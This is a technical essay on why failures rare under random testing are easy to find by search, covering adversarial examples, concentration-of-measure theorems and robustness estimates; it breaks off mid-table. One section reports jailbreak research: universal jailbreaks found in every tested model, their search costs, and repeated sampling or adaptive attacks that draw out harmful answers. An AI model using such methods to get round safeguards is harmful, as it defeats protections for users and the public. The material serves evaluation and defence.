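# Failures that are rare under random sampling but easy to find by search

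## Failure rate, distance to failure and the cost of finding one

A computer system can pass millions of random tests and still fail within minutes when someone tries to make it fail. Machine-learning researchers have known this about image classifiers since 2013, and have since found the same thing in language models and game-playing programs. In an extreme case, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested a small neural network on 20 million random points from an artificial dataset without one error, then found errors close to ordinary points by searching for them. Both results are possible because random testing measures how common failures are, while the ease of finding one by search depends on how close failures are to ordinary inputs and how much help the searcher gets along the way.

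### Four terms

A system's *failure set* is all the inputs on which it does something it must not do. An image classifier's failure set contains the images it mislabels, and a chatbot's contains the prompts that lead it to give a forbidden answer.

The *failure rate* is the probability that a randomly drawn input lies in the failure set. It is defined only for a given distribution, which specifies which inputs can come up and how often. The same classifier has different failure rates on holiday photographs and X-rays.

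The *distance to the nearest failure* is the smallest change to an ordinary input that makes the system fail. It too needs a stated measure, such as the change in pixel brightness or the number of words replaced. The *search cost* is the number of attempts, the amount of computation or the money a given method needs to find a failure.

For a failure set E, Gilmer and colleagues write the failure rate as μ(E) and the average distance to the nearest failure as d(E). People were surprised that image classifiers can have small values of both, so that hardly any inputs are errors but most inputs have an error close by. Unlike these two quantities, the effort needed to find a failure depends on the searcher as well as the system. Finding the nearest error is in general NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Gilmer and colleagues therefore estimated the distance with a standard search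 method. Their estimate can be too large but not too small, because the search may stop at an error and miss a nearer one.

### A lock with 20 switches

A lock with 20 two-way switches might open on exactly one of its 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings. If opening counts as the failure and every setting is equally likely, the failure rate is about one in a million. Someone guessing at random needs about a million tries on average, or half that if they never repeat a setting.

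If each switch now has a light that comes on when the switch is in the right position, anyone can open the lock by flipping the switches whose lights are off. This takes ten flips on average and 20 at most. The failure set is still the same single setting, so the failure rate is unchanged, and the nearest failure is still ten switches away from an average starting point. But the feedback from the lights reduces the search from a million tries to at most 20 flips. A single dial showing only the number of correct switches would be nearly as useful, because the searcher could flip one switch at a time and flip it back if the number fell. Both methods are *directed search*, in which the searcher chooses each new input based on how the system responded to earlier ones.

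The distance to failure can also vary while the failure rate stays the same. Suppose a bigger lock has 40 switches and opens on 2²⁰ of its 2⁴⁰ settings, so the failure rate is again one in 1,048,576. If the lock opens whenever the first 20 switches are right, regardless of the other 20, a random setting is ten flips from opening on average. If the same number of opening settings are scattered at random, the average drops to between five and six. This is because every setting has about 4.6 million others within six flips, and at a rate of about one in a million, at least one of them will very probably open the lock.

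### What random testing can show

*Random testing* means running a system on inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution and counting the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

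*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying the risk of AI agents, credits bounds of this type to Clopper and Pearson (1934) and Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

Under this rule, rarer failures need proportionally more trials. It takes 300 clean trials to put the rate below one in a hundred, and three million to put it below one in a million. Gilmer and colleagues tested 20 million points without finding an error, which puts their network's error rate below about one in 6.7 million but doesn't rule out errors.

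For language models the usual test sets are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts are enough for a 95% chance of catching a model with a 1% harm rate. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520, so a clean result on it provides real evidence about harms that frequent, but almost none about rarer ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to get through all 520 cleanly as a model that fails once in 2,000, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two apart. Kaur adds that a measured harm rate depends on how the testers drew out the behaviour and how they scored it, so it can change while the model stays the same.

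In practice, testing usually turns up failures, which developers fix or plan for and then carry on. They then want to know how likely the next session is to bring a kind of failure they haven't seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on that probability. The bound stays valid even if developers monitor it during testing and stop as soon as it looks low enough, which would invalidate bounds designed for a fixed number of trials. The guarantee applies to a stated distribution of inputs after release. The test tasks can come from a different distribution, with a correction, but the bound is still on the chance of a new failure in ordinary use.

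Someone searching for a failure does not draw inputs from that distribution. In the lock example, a tester who tries 100,000 random settings has a 91% chance of never seeing the lock open, with or without the lights. Random testing therefore doesn't reveal that opening the lock takes a million tries without the lights but only 20 flips with them.

### Many attempts

The formula for a clean run also gives, when turned round, the chance that someone who keeps trying will succeed. If each attempt independently has probability p, the probability of at least one failure of the system in N attempts is

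1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.01, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% over 90 attempts and about 98% over 400, even though the system itself does not get worse.

This matters for language models because they normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce either a refusal or a harmful answer. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the probability that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times in the same wording. Their stricter automated judge classified no answers as harmful after one attempt per request, but after 100 attempts it had classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. Some of this increase may come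 from judging errors, because picking the worst of 100 answers also picks out the judge's mistakes, and some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. With a cruder judge, which only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, the share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful rose from 0% to 100%.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt helps with the next. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or when an attack adapts to the answers. Using the lights to open the lock is an example of adapting to the answers. A set of 20 independent tries would open the lock about once in 50,000 times, while 20 flips guided by the lights always open it.

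### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An *adversarial example* is an input made by a small, deliberate change to an ordinary one so that the system errs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. It used an optimisation method to look for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's label for it. The method succeeded with every picture on every network studied, and the changes were hard to see. For one network that read handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1 were enough to make every label wrong. Larger random changes did much less damage: noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%. Even when noise made the digits hardly readable to people, the network still labelled about half of them correctly. The paper described the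 failures as "pockets" that random sampling around a picture seldom hits but optimisation finds easily. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that linear classifiers have the same problem as deep networks.

More than a decade of work has reduced the problem in image classifiers but not eliminated it. The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both unaltered and under every change up to a fixed size. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0% when each pixel value can change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*,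 compared 98 specially hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers under the same limit. The most robust labels 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack. Nobody can check every possible change to an image, so these figures come from running a fixed collection of strong attacks. A successful attack proves that a failure exists within the allowed distance, but failures may also exist that none of the attacks find, so true robust accuracy may be lower than the published number.

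A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting round the safeguards that a developer has put on a model, and researchers "consistently find" them (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute says the institute found one in every system it tested, but the effort required varied enormously. For biological misuse, the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an increase from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of the search in dollars. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and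 GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300.

All of these figures measure the search effort a particular team needed with particular methods, so a better method could reduce any of them. They are also weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves with ordinary users. A low failure rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't indicate how much effort a search will take. *CART* (2026) compared replaying fixed test prompts with a search that adapts to the model's answers, and found the largest gaps between the two where the failure rate on the fixed prompts was near zero.

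### Who does the searching

Three searchers matter for AI systems: a user who optimises for a result, an attacker, and the model itself.

Users can search for failures without meaning to. An engineer who has a neural network score ten thousand candidate designs, then builds the one with the top score, is searching the network's inputs. The network is more likely to have overrated the winning design than a typical one. Someone who regenerates a chatbot's answer until it agrees with them is doing the same on a smaller scale.

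An attacker needs to find only one failure. If it works for many requests, the attacker can search once and reuse the result, which is why AISI and FAR.AI measure how much effort it takes to find universal jailbreaks.

A model can do the searching itself when it plans, because a planner chooses which situations to steer towards. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied game programs in which a language model writes out the rules as code and a planner then searches that code for good moves. The code is usually tested by comparing it with the true rules on random play-throughs. In one board game the code lacked a tie-break rule that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. If a rule comes up in a share r of random play-throughs, N of them will all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, so a test of 100 play-throughs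 would miss this one about 8% of the time. Code without the rule could therefore pass with a perfect score, yet a planner using it scored 0.404 per game, where an even match gives 0.495. The planner reached the positions where the missing rule mattered by searching for winning moves, without any attacker involved.

Aguilar Martín also built a small game by hand, Beacon, to show the effect at its most extreme. The flawed code made no mistakes in 8,156 random checks but then lost every game. A directed search found the flaw after checking 17 positions.

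## The view that high-dimensional geometry puts errors close to almost every input

Search may succeed because there is a failure close to wherever it starts. According to the geometric view of adversarial examples, almost every input in a high-dimensional space is close to a failure, whatever the system's design or training, unless the set of failures is extraordinarily small. The argument uses no facts about neural networks, only theorems about how area and volume are distributed in high-dimensional shapes. Some of these theorems are much older than the study of adversarial examples.

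### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

The unit sphere in n dimensions consists of all points whose squared coordinates add up to 1. Any point can serve as the north pole, with x₁ as the height of other points above the equator. The squared coordinates of a random point all have the same average, so the average of x₁² is 1/n, and a typical height is about 1/√n. When n is large, the heights of random points closely follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.

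On a globe (n = 3) of radius 1, the band within 0.1 of the equator's plane holds 10% of the area. On a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, the standard deviation of a random point's height relative to that plane is only 0.045, and the same band holds about 97% of the area. This is true of every equator, since the choice of pole was arbitrary.

The *expansion* of a set by a distance r is the set together with all points within r of it. A hemisphere covers half of a sphere. If the sphere has radius 1, expanding the hemisphere by 0.1 increases its share to 55% in three dimensions but to about 99% in 500 dimensions, where nearly all the points in the other half lie close to the equator. This is an example of *concentration of measure*, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not too small.

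The example proves this only for hemispheres, but any other set covering half the sphere grows at least as much when it expands by the same distance. This follows from an *isoperimetric inequality*, a theorem giving the least amount by which a set of a given size must grow when it expands. In the plane, a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area, so it gains the least area from a thin extra layer. On a sphere, the shape that gains least is a *cap*, the part of the sphere above some height, and a hemisphere is the cap that covers half. In 1977, Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved the version of this theorem that Gilmer and colleagues apply to classification errors.

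### The arrangement that keeps errors farthest away

Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the points on a sphere. Its errors might form one block or thousands of scattered pockets. In either case, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is

d(E) = ∫₀^∞ (share of the sphere farther than r from E) dr.

Among error sets of the same size, a cap grows least when expanded by any distance r, so it leaves the largest share of the sphere uncovered. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is therefore largest when all the errors lie in a single cap around one pole.

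Even if the errors all lie in a single cap of the sphere, they are still close to nearly all the other points. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere extends from the pole, at height 1, down to a height of about 0.10, and most of the remaining points lie just below its rim.

Gilmer and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds for any classifier. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Put the cap at the north pole, so that the errors are the points with x₁ > α/√n for some number α.
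2. Since x₁√n is approximately a standard normal variable Z, the error rate is μ = P(Z > α) = 1 − Φ(α), where Φ(α) is the probability that Z is at most α. Therefore α = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).
3. Near the equator, moving towards the pole raises a point's height by almost exactly the distance moved. A point at height x₁ is therefore about α/√n − x₁ from the cap, or 0 if it is already inside.
4. Averaging over the sphere gives (αΦ(α) + φ(α))/√n, where φ is the normal density. When errors are rare this is almost the same as α/√n. At μ = 1%, for example, the numerator is 2.330 and α is 2.326.

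The cap is the best case, so for any error set

d(E) ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

The derivation uses the normal approximation. Gilmer and colleagues checked it by measuring the distances from a million random points to actual caps, and the measurements agreed closely with the approximation.

| Error rate μ | Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) | Largest average distance, n = 500 | Largest average distance, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
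| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 | 0.048 |
| 1 in ten million | 5.20 | 0.23 | 0.052 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 0.27 | 0.060 |

For scale, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the errors. For rare errors, Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) grows roughly like √(2 ln(1/μ)), so doubling the distance again requires a far larger reduction in the error rate. Increasing the distance from 0.23 to 0.46 would require an error rate of about one in 10²⁵.

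The required error rate falls sharply as the dimension n grows. For the nearest error to be an average of 0.2 away from an input, the error rate must be about four in a million when n = 500 and below one in 10⁴⁴ when n = 5,000, which is too low for any random test to confirm.

The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. It is only an upper limit, so errors can be much closer than the table shows.

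### The two-spheres experiment

To compare trained networks with the bound, Gilmer and colleagues built a dataset in which the right answer is always known. Its points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify which sphere a point is on. The network that made no errors on their 20 million random test points, 10 million from each sphere, had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 50 million points.

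Their search began at a random point and took small steps in the direction that most increased the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. After every step it moved the point back onto its sphere, so the true label never changed and each new point was as valid an input as the first. This ruled out a popular explanation, that adversarial examples lie outside the range of the real data. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

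Two-dimensional slices through the space show how the network could pass the random test but fail the search. In a random slice, the network's boundary between the classes was close to a perfect circle. In a slice through two of the worst errors, the network classified every point on the outer circle as part of the inner sphere. Slices like that make up so little of the space that none of 20 million random points fell in one.

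The bound does not fully account for the average distance of 0.18 to the nearest error. The network made no errors in 10 million random tests on the inner sphere, so by the rule of three its error rate there is below about one in 3.3 million. If the errors formed a cap of that size, they would be 0.22 away on average, and a smaller cap would be farther away.

The match was better for less accurate networks, whose error rates random testing can measure. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error at several stages of training. The average distance was always close to the value for a cap. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed much the same curve as a network with a single hidden layer. On this task, changing the design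 could hardly have moved the errors farther away without making them rarer.

Dimension had the effect the theory predicts. When the researchers repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search eventually stopped finding errors. With 100 dimensions, the average distance settled at about 0.7.

### A network that averages its mistakes away

The single-layer design, which Gilmer and colleagues call the quadratic network, makes it possible to see exactly where errors come from. It assigns a point to the outer sphere when

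α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are coefficients that depend on the network's weights. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range. The network then had no errors and therefore no adversarial examples, so on this dataset errors are avoidable.

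When trained on only a million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its coefficients were out of range. (The paper's text reports 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate near 10⁻²⁰, while one of its figures gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.) A random point's length is spread across all 500 axes, so the sum is close to the average of the coefficients, and those that are too high cancel those that are too low. For a point lying mainly along one axis, the sum is close to that axis's coefficient. If that coefficient is above 1, the network assigns such a point on the inner sphere to the outer one. These points are extremely rare in a random sample, but a search can reach them by moving along the axis.

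Training has the same weakness as random testing because both rely on averages. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with perfect coefficients and then trained it. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps their search could find errors again. They also calculated that in 2,000 dimensions, a simplified version of this network could ignore 62% of its input and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

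They also conclude that adversarial examples on these spheres have no special feature that a filter could detect. Almost any error has a correctly classified point close by, so an error found by search is no different in kind from one found by chance.

### When all the classes share one sphere

The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so a perfect classifier could resist small changes to its inputs. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) considers classes that all lie on the same sphere, where even a perfect classifier may be unable to resist such changes.

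In the theorem, the images of each class c can follow any distribution on the sphere whose density is bounded. V_c is the highest density of the class divided by the density of a uniform distribution, so a class that spreads evenly over a tenth of the sphere has V_c = 10. The theorem applies to any class whose label covers at most half of the sphere. Since the classifier gives each point only one label, this excludes at most one class.

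Take a random image from such a class. With probability at least

1 − V_c √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

the classifier either mislabels it or gives a different label to some point within ε of it. The proof is short:

1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c. Everything outside R covers at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, expanding this outside region by ε covers at least as much as expanding a hemisphere by ε. A bound from Milman and Schechtman (1986) shows that the expanded hemisphere leaves at most √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere uncovered.
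3. An image of class c is safe only if it lies in R and more than ε from the outside region. The safe points are therefore exactly the ones that the expansion leaves uncovered.
4. No region can hold more than V_c times as much of the class as it holds of the sphere's area. Multiplying the bound in step 2 by V_c therefore limits the probability that a random image of the class is safe, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the theorem.

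The proof does not depend on the shape of R, so it covers every possible classifier. In 500 dimensions with ten equal classes that fill the sphere, at least 97% of images are unsafe at ε = 0.15. If each class covers only a thousandth of the sphere, the same guarantee requires ε = 0.20, and if each covers a millionth, it requires ε = 0.26. A distribution can avoid this result only if its density limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

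The theorem counts any nearby change of label, even one that is correct because the true class also changes. By itself, it proves that a boundary between labels runs close to almost every image. A nearby boundary implies errors only if the true class stays the same within that distance, as people generally expect for very small changes to a photograph.

### Pixels, cubes and the role of density

A digital image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube, not on a sphere. No single shape expands most slowly in a cube, so Shafahi and colleagues use a result about normal distributions instead. A simple function turns each coordinate of a random normal vector into a uniform value between 0 and 1. It shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π) ≈ 2.5, so sets in the cube expand at least as fast as the matching sets of normal vectors.

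For ordinary straight-line distance, the probability that an image is unsafe is then at least

1 − U_c exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U_c is the highest density of the class, on a scale where uniformly random pixels have density 1. (The paper prints 2π in the exponent, but the inequality it starts from gives π.)

The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the cube's longest diagonal, √n, grows with it. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the diagonal is about 55. With U_c = 1, at most 0.7% of images are safe from changes of length 1, and fewer than one in a million from changes of length 2. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 2 moves each value by about 9 steps out of 255. Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for changes to only a few values. With the same density, changing 114 of the 3,072 values is enough to produce an error for 97% of images.

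A simple classifier shows why distances to a boundary in a cube are so short. Suppose it labels images by whether one value is above or below a half. Changing that value by at most a half moves any image to the boundary, even though opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart.

If each value can change by at most 8 steps out of 255, the usual robustness limit, the same classifier would keep the same label for about 94% of uniformly random images. The cube theorem therefore gives little information about the robust accuracies that researchers usually report for CIFAR-10.

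The guarantee also depends heavily on U_c. U_c is 1 for images of pure static, and much higher for classes of recognisable pictures because they are far more concentrated. Once U_c passes about 3.6 million, nothing is guaranteed for changes of length 2.

Another of the paper's theorems shows that more dimensions do not always help the attacker. The theorem concerns MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, with each pixel replaced by a block of b × b identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b², and it multiplies both the length of the images and the change needed to fool every possible classifier by b. Relative to the image, the digits are no easier to attack, because U_c rises just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. The geometric argument therefore requires data that spread widely through a high-dimensional space, and the main dispute is whether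 photographs do.

### Beyond spheres and cubes

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument works in any space where measure concentrates, even if nobody knows which shape grows slowest there. Let c(b) be the largest share of the space that can remain uncovered after a set covering at least half of the space expands by b. If the error rate μ is greater than c(b₁), the error set covers more than half of the space after expanding by b₁.

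The points within b₁ of an error make up more than half of the space. Otherwise, the remaining points would make up at least half, and expanding them by b₁ would cover all but c(b₁) of the space. Since c(b₁) is less than μ, that expansion would reach an error, which is impossible because the remaining points are all more than b₁ from every error. Expanding the set of points within b₁ of an error by a further b₂ then covers all but c(b₂) of the space, so almost every point is within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

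Spheres, cubes, normal distributions, the set of all rotations and the set of all orderings of a list all concentrate in this way. So does any system of n independent parts, if distance is the number of parts changed. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that in such a system, the average distance to a failure set with rate μ is at most √(n ln(1/μ)/2).

For the lock with 20 switches and one opening setting, the theorem gives an upper limit of 11.8 on the average number of flips needed to open it. The true average is ten, or half of the switches, so the theorem hardly constrains a system this small. If a lock has 10,000 switches and opens on one in a million settings, the limit is about 263 flips, or 2.6% of the switches, wherever the opening settings are. The theorem applies to any set of unwanted inputs, not only to classification errors. As the number of dimensions grows, the distance as a fraction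 of that number shrinks towards zero unless the failure rate falls exponentially.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply it to training sets, treating each example as one of the independent parts. Suppose a deterministic training method has a 1% chance of drawing a set of 50,000 examples that leads to a bad model. Someone who knows the whole training set could raise that chance to 99% by replacing at most about 680 examples with correctly labelled ones. Like the rest of the paper, this proves only that the change exists. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives efficient algorithms for finding such changes in some of these spaces.

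These theorems consider a fixed classifier and a random input. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) instead considers a fixed input and a network with random weights. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image. If all rotations of those weights are equally likely, a fixed input behaves like a random choice from all its rotated versions. If the network's output is positive for a fair share of those versions and negative for a fair share, concentration of measure implies that almost every version is close to a point where the output changes sign.

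The distance from an input to a nearby error is of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and d is the number of values at each position. Daniely's result extends earlier ones on fully connected networks, in which every unit of the first layer receives the whole input. The networks are untrained, so the errors cannot come from a flawed training method or unrepresentative data.

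However, the theorem's constants are large. It guarantees, with 98% probability, a change of sign within a distance of 10% of any input's length only once d reaches about 15,000. In a colour photograph, d is only three unless the first layer treats large patches as single positions.

### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses a more realistic model of photographs, in which images can occupy only a thin, curved surface among all possible arrangements of pixels and need not fill a sphere or a cube. It assumes that a generator produces each image from a list of d random normal numbers, as many image-making neural networks do. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change to the list makes only a small change to the image.

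The isoperimetric inequality then applies to the lists. If a set has probability Φ(a), expanding it by r raises its probability to at least Φ(a + r), however large d is. If no label covers more than half of the images, a change of length 2 to the list can change the label of more than 80% of the images. A typical list has length √d, so this change is a fifth of the list's length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. If the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the image moves by at most 2L. The generator could also have produced the altered image.

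The paper also offers an explanation of why an attack that works on one network often works on others. If two classifiers disagree on only a small share δ of images, the guaranteed share of images for which a single change can alter both labels is at most 2δ lower than the guarantee for one classifier.

Fawzi and colleagues compared their bounds with real classifiers, using generators with d = 100. The theory guarantees that, for a quarter of images, the label can be changed by altering the image by at most 36% of its length on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 10% on CIFAR-10. In practice, changes of about 3% on SVHN and between 0.5% and 0.8% on CIFAR-10 were enough, even when the altered image had to come from the generator. The bounds were about 11 to 21 times as large as these changes.

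Part of this gap comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. When the researchers measured changes to the list instead of the image, which avoids that estimate, the gap was a factor of 2.4 to 6.4. Geometry limits how robust a classifier can be, but these classifiers were well below that limit, so better training could still have helped.

The theorem holds for every way of sorting images into classes, including the way people do it. If natural images come from a smooth generator with very large d, then small changes must exist that would fool people too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that, conversely, if people are robust to such changes, natural images cannot come from a generator of that kind. With d = 100, the bounds are loose enough to avoid a contradiction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, restates the sphere theorems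 and concludes that geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, since real images may have structure that a uniform sphere lacks.

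## The view that real data escape the geometric theorems

The theorems about spheres and cubes apply to data spread widely through the space, and photographs may not be spread that way. Almost every point in the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images is coloured static. If pictures of cats and pictures of ships occupy two tiny regions with plenty of static between them, a classifier can put its boundary in the static, far from both. People seldom change their minds about a photograph because of alterations they can hardly see, which suggests that something like this is possible. The theorems apply to people's labels too, so either photographs don't meet their assumptions or the distances they guarantee are too large to matter.

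### Robustness requires data packed into little volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are packed into very little of the space. A class is *localised* if nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", but this property makes robustness possible, unlike concentration of measure, which makes it harder.

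The theorem is about data inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. Suppose a classifier errs on at most a share δ of inputs even when someone can move each input by up to ε. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier gives that class's label. The proof takes three steps:

1. An input of the class is safe only if it lies inside the label's region and more than ε from the region's edge.
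2. Removing a layer of thickness ε from a ball of radius 1 leaves (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volumes of high-dimensional shapes, no region inside the ball keeps a larger fraction.
3. Since (1 − ε)ⁿ is less than exp(−nε), the safe inputs fit into a volume of C exp(−nε), and they hold at least 1 − δ of the class's probability.

With 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, and ε = 0.01, the layer contains all but about one part in 25 trillion of the ball.

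Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that only a small share γ of any class lies within 2ε of the sets that hold the other classes. A classifier can then label every point within ε of a set with that set's class and err on at most δ + γ of inputs under attack.

One of their examples uses the same sphere as the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. Class 1 surrounds a point P, and its members are equally likely to be at any distance from P up to 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, class 1 occupies less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰ of the sphere. The obvious classifier puts its boundary 0.1 from P. An attacker who can move points by 0.01 can change the label of only a tenth of class 1, the part between 0.09 and 0.1 from P. The attacker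 can change almost no labels in class 2, because nearly all of the sphere is about a quarter-turn from P. If the classes are equally common, the classifier errs on about 5% of inputs under attack, and adding dimensions does not raise that figure.

The sphere theorem's guarantee weakens as the highest density of a class rises. Here the density near P has no upper limit, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the example doesn't contradict it. The example proves that a robust classifier exists for such data, but in general the proof doesn't show how to find one.

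### Dimension or data

Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of adversarial examples. Part of their evidence is that ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged MNIST digits, which in theory are no easier to attack than the originals. They then used *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, and found that doubling the width of the images doubled the change needed to fool the network, as the theory requires of the best classifier. The weakness of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

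Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). The two problems have almost the same dimension, and both have ten classes. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Neighbouring pixels match less closely in photographs than in enlarged digits, so photographs spread through more of the cube. The researchers attribute at least part of the difference in vulnerability to this spread. However, photographs are also harder to learn, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of spread from that of difficulty.

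Most benchmarks limit the change to each pixel value, and the cube theorem guarantees almost nothing under such limits. The formula for straight-line distance still applies, but ε is now the change to a single value, which cannot exceed 1. At the usual limit of 8 steps out of 255, the formula gives a probability of at least −4 even for images of pure static, which is true of any probability. A better proof could not improve the bound much, because some sets in the cube expand almost as slowly as it allows.

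### Measuring how close errors have to be

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to estimate, for real image sets, the lowest error rate under attack that any classifier could achieve if it mislabels a share α of images. The error rate under attack is the share of images that lie in the classifier's error set or within ε of it.

Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, and nobody can try every possible error set. The researchers therefore worked from samples and considered only simple shapes. For a limit on each pixel value, they used everything outside a collection of boxes:

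1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded regions come first.
2. Sort the most crowded images into clusters and put a box around each cluster.
3. Count everything outside the boxes as an error, and adjust how many images the boxes cover until at least a share α lies outside.
4. Count the test images that are errors or lie within ε of one.

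They proved that the best result for shapes of this kind approaches the true limit as the numbers of boxes and images grow. Sampling error aside, the estimate is too high because the number of boxes is finite and the clustering method may miss the best arrangement.

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) replaced the boxes with a single flat boundary and counted everything on one side as an error. Their program tries boundaries based on the directions in which the images vary most, and keeps the one with the fewest images close to its error side. They tested it on artificial data from a normal distribution in 784 dimensions, for which theory gives the exact answer. With an error rate of 5% and changes of up to 1 in each value, the true limit is 25.95%. The flat boundary gave an estimate of 26.37%, and the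 boxes gave 89.75%.

The table compares both estimates with classifiers that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 and had hardened by adversarial training.

| Images and largest change per value | Error set | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boxes | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Flat boundary | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Hardened classifier | 1.20% | 10.70% |
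| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes | 14.22% | 29.21% |
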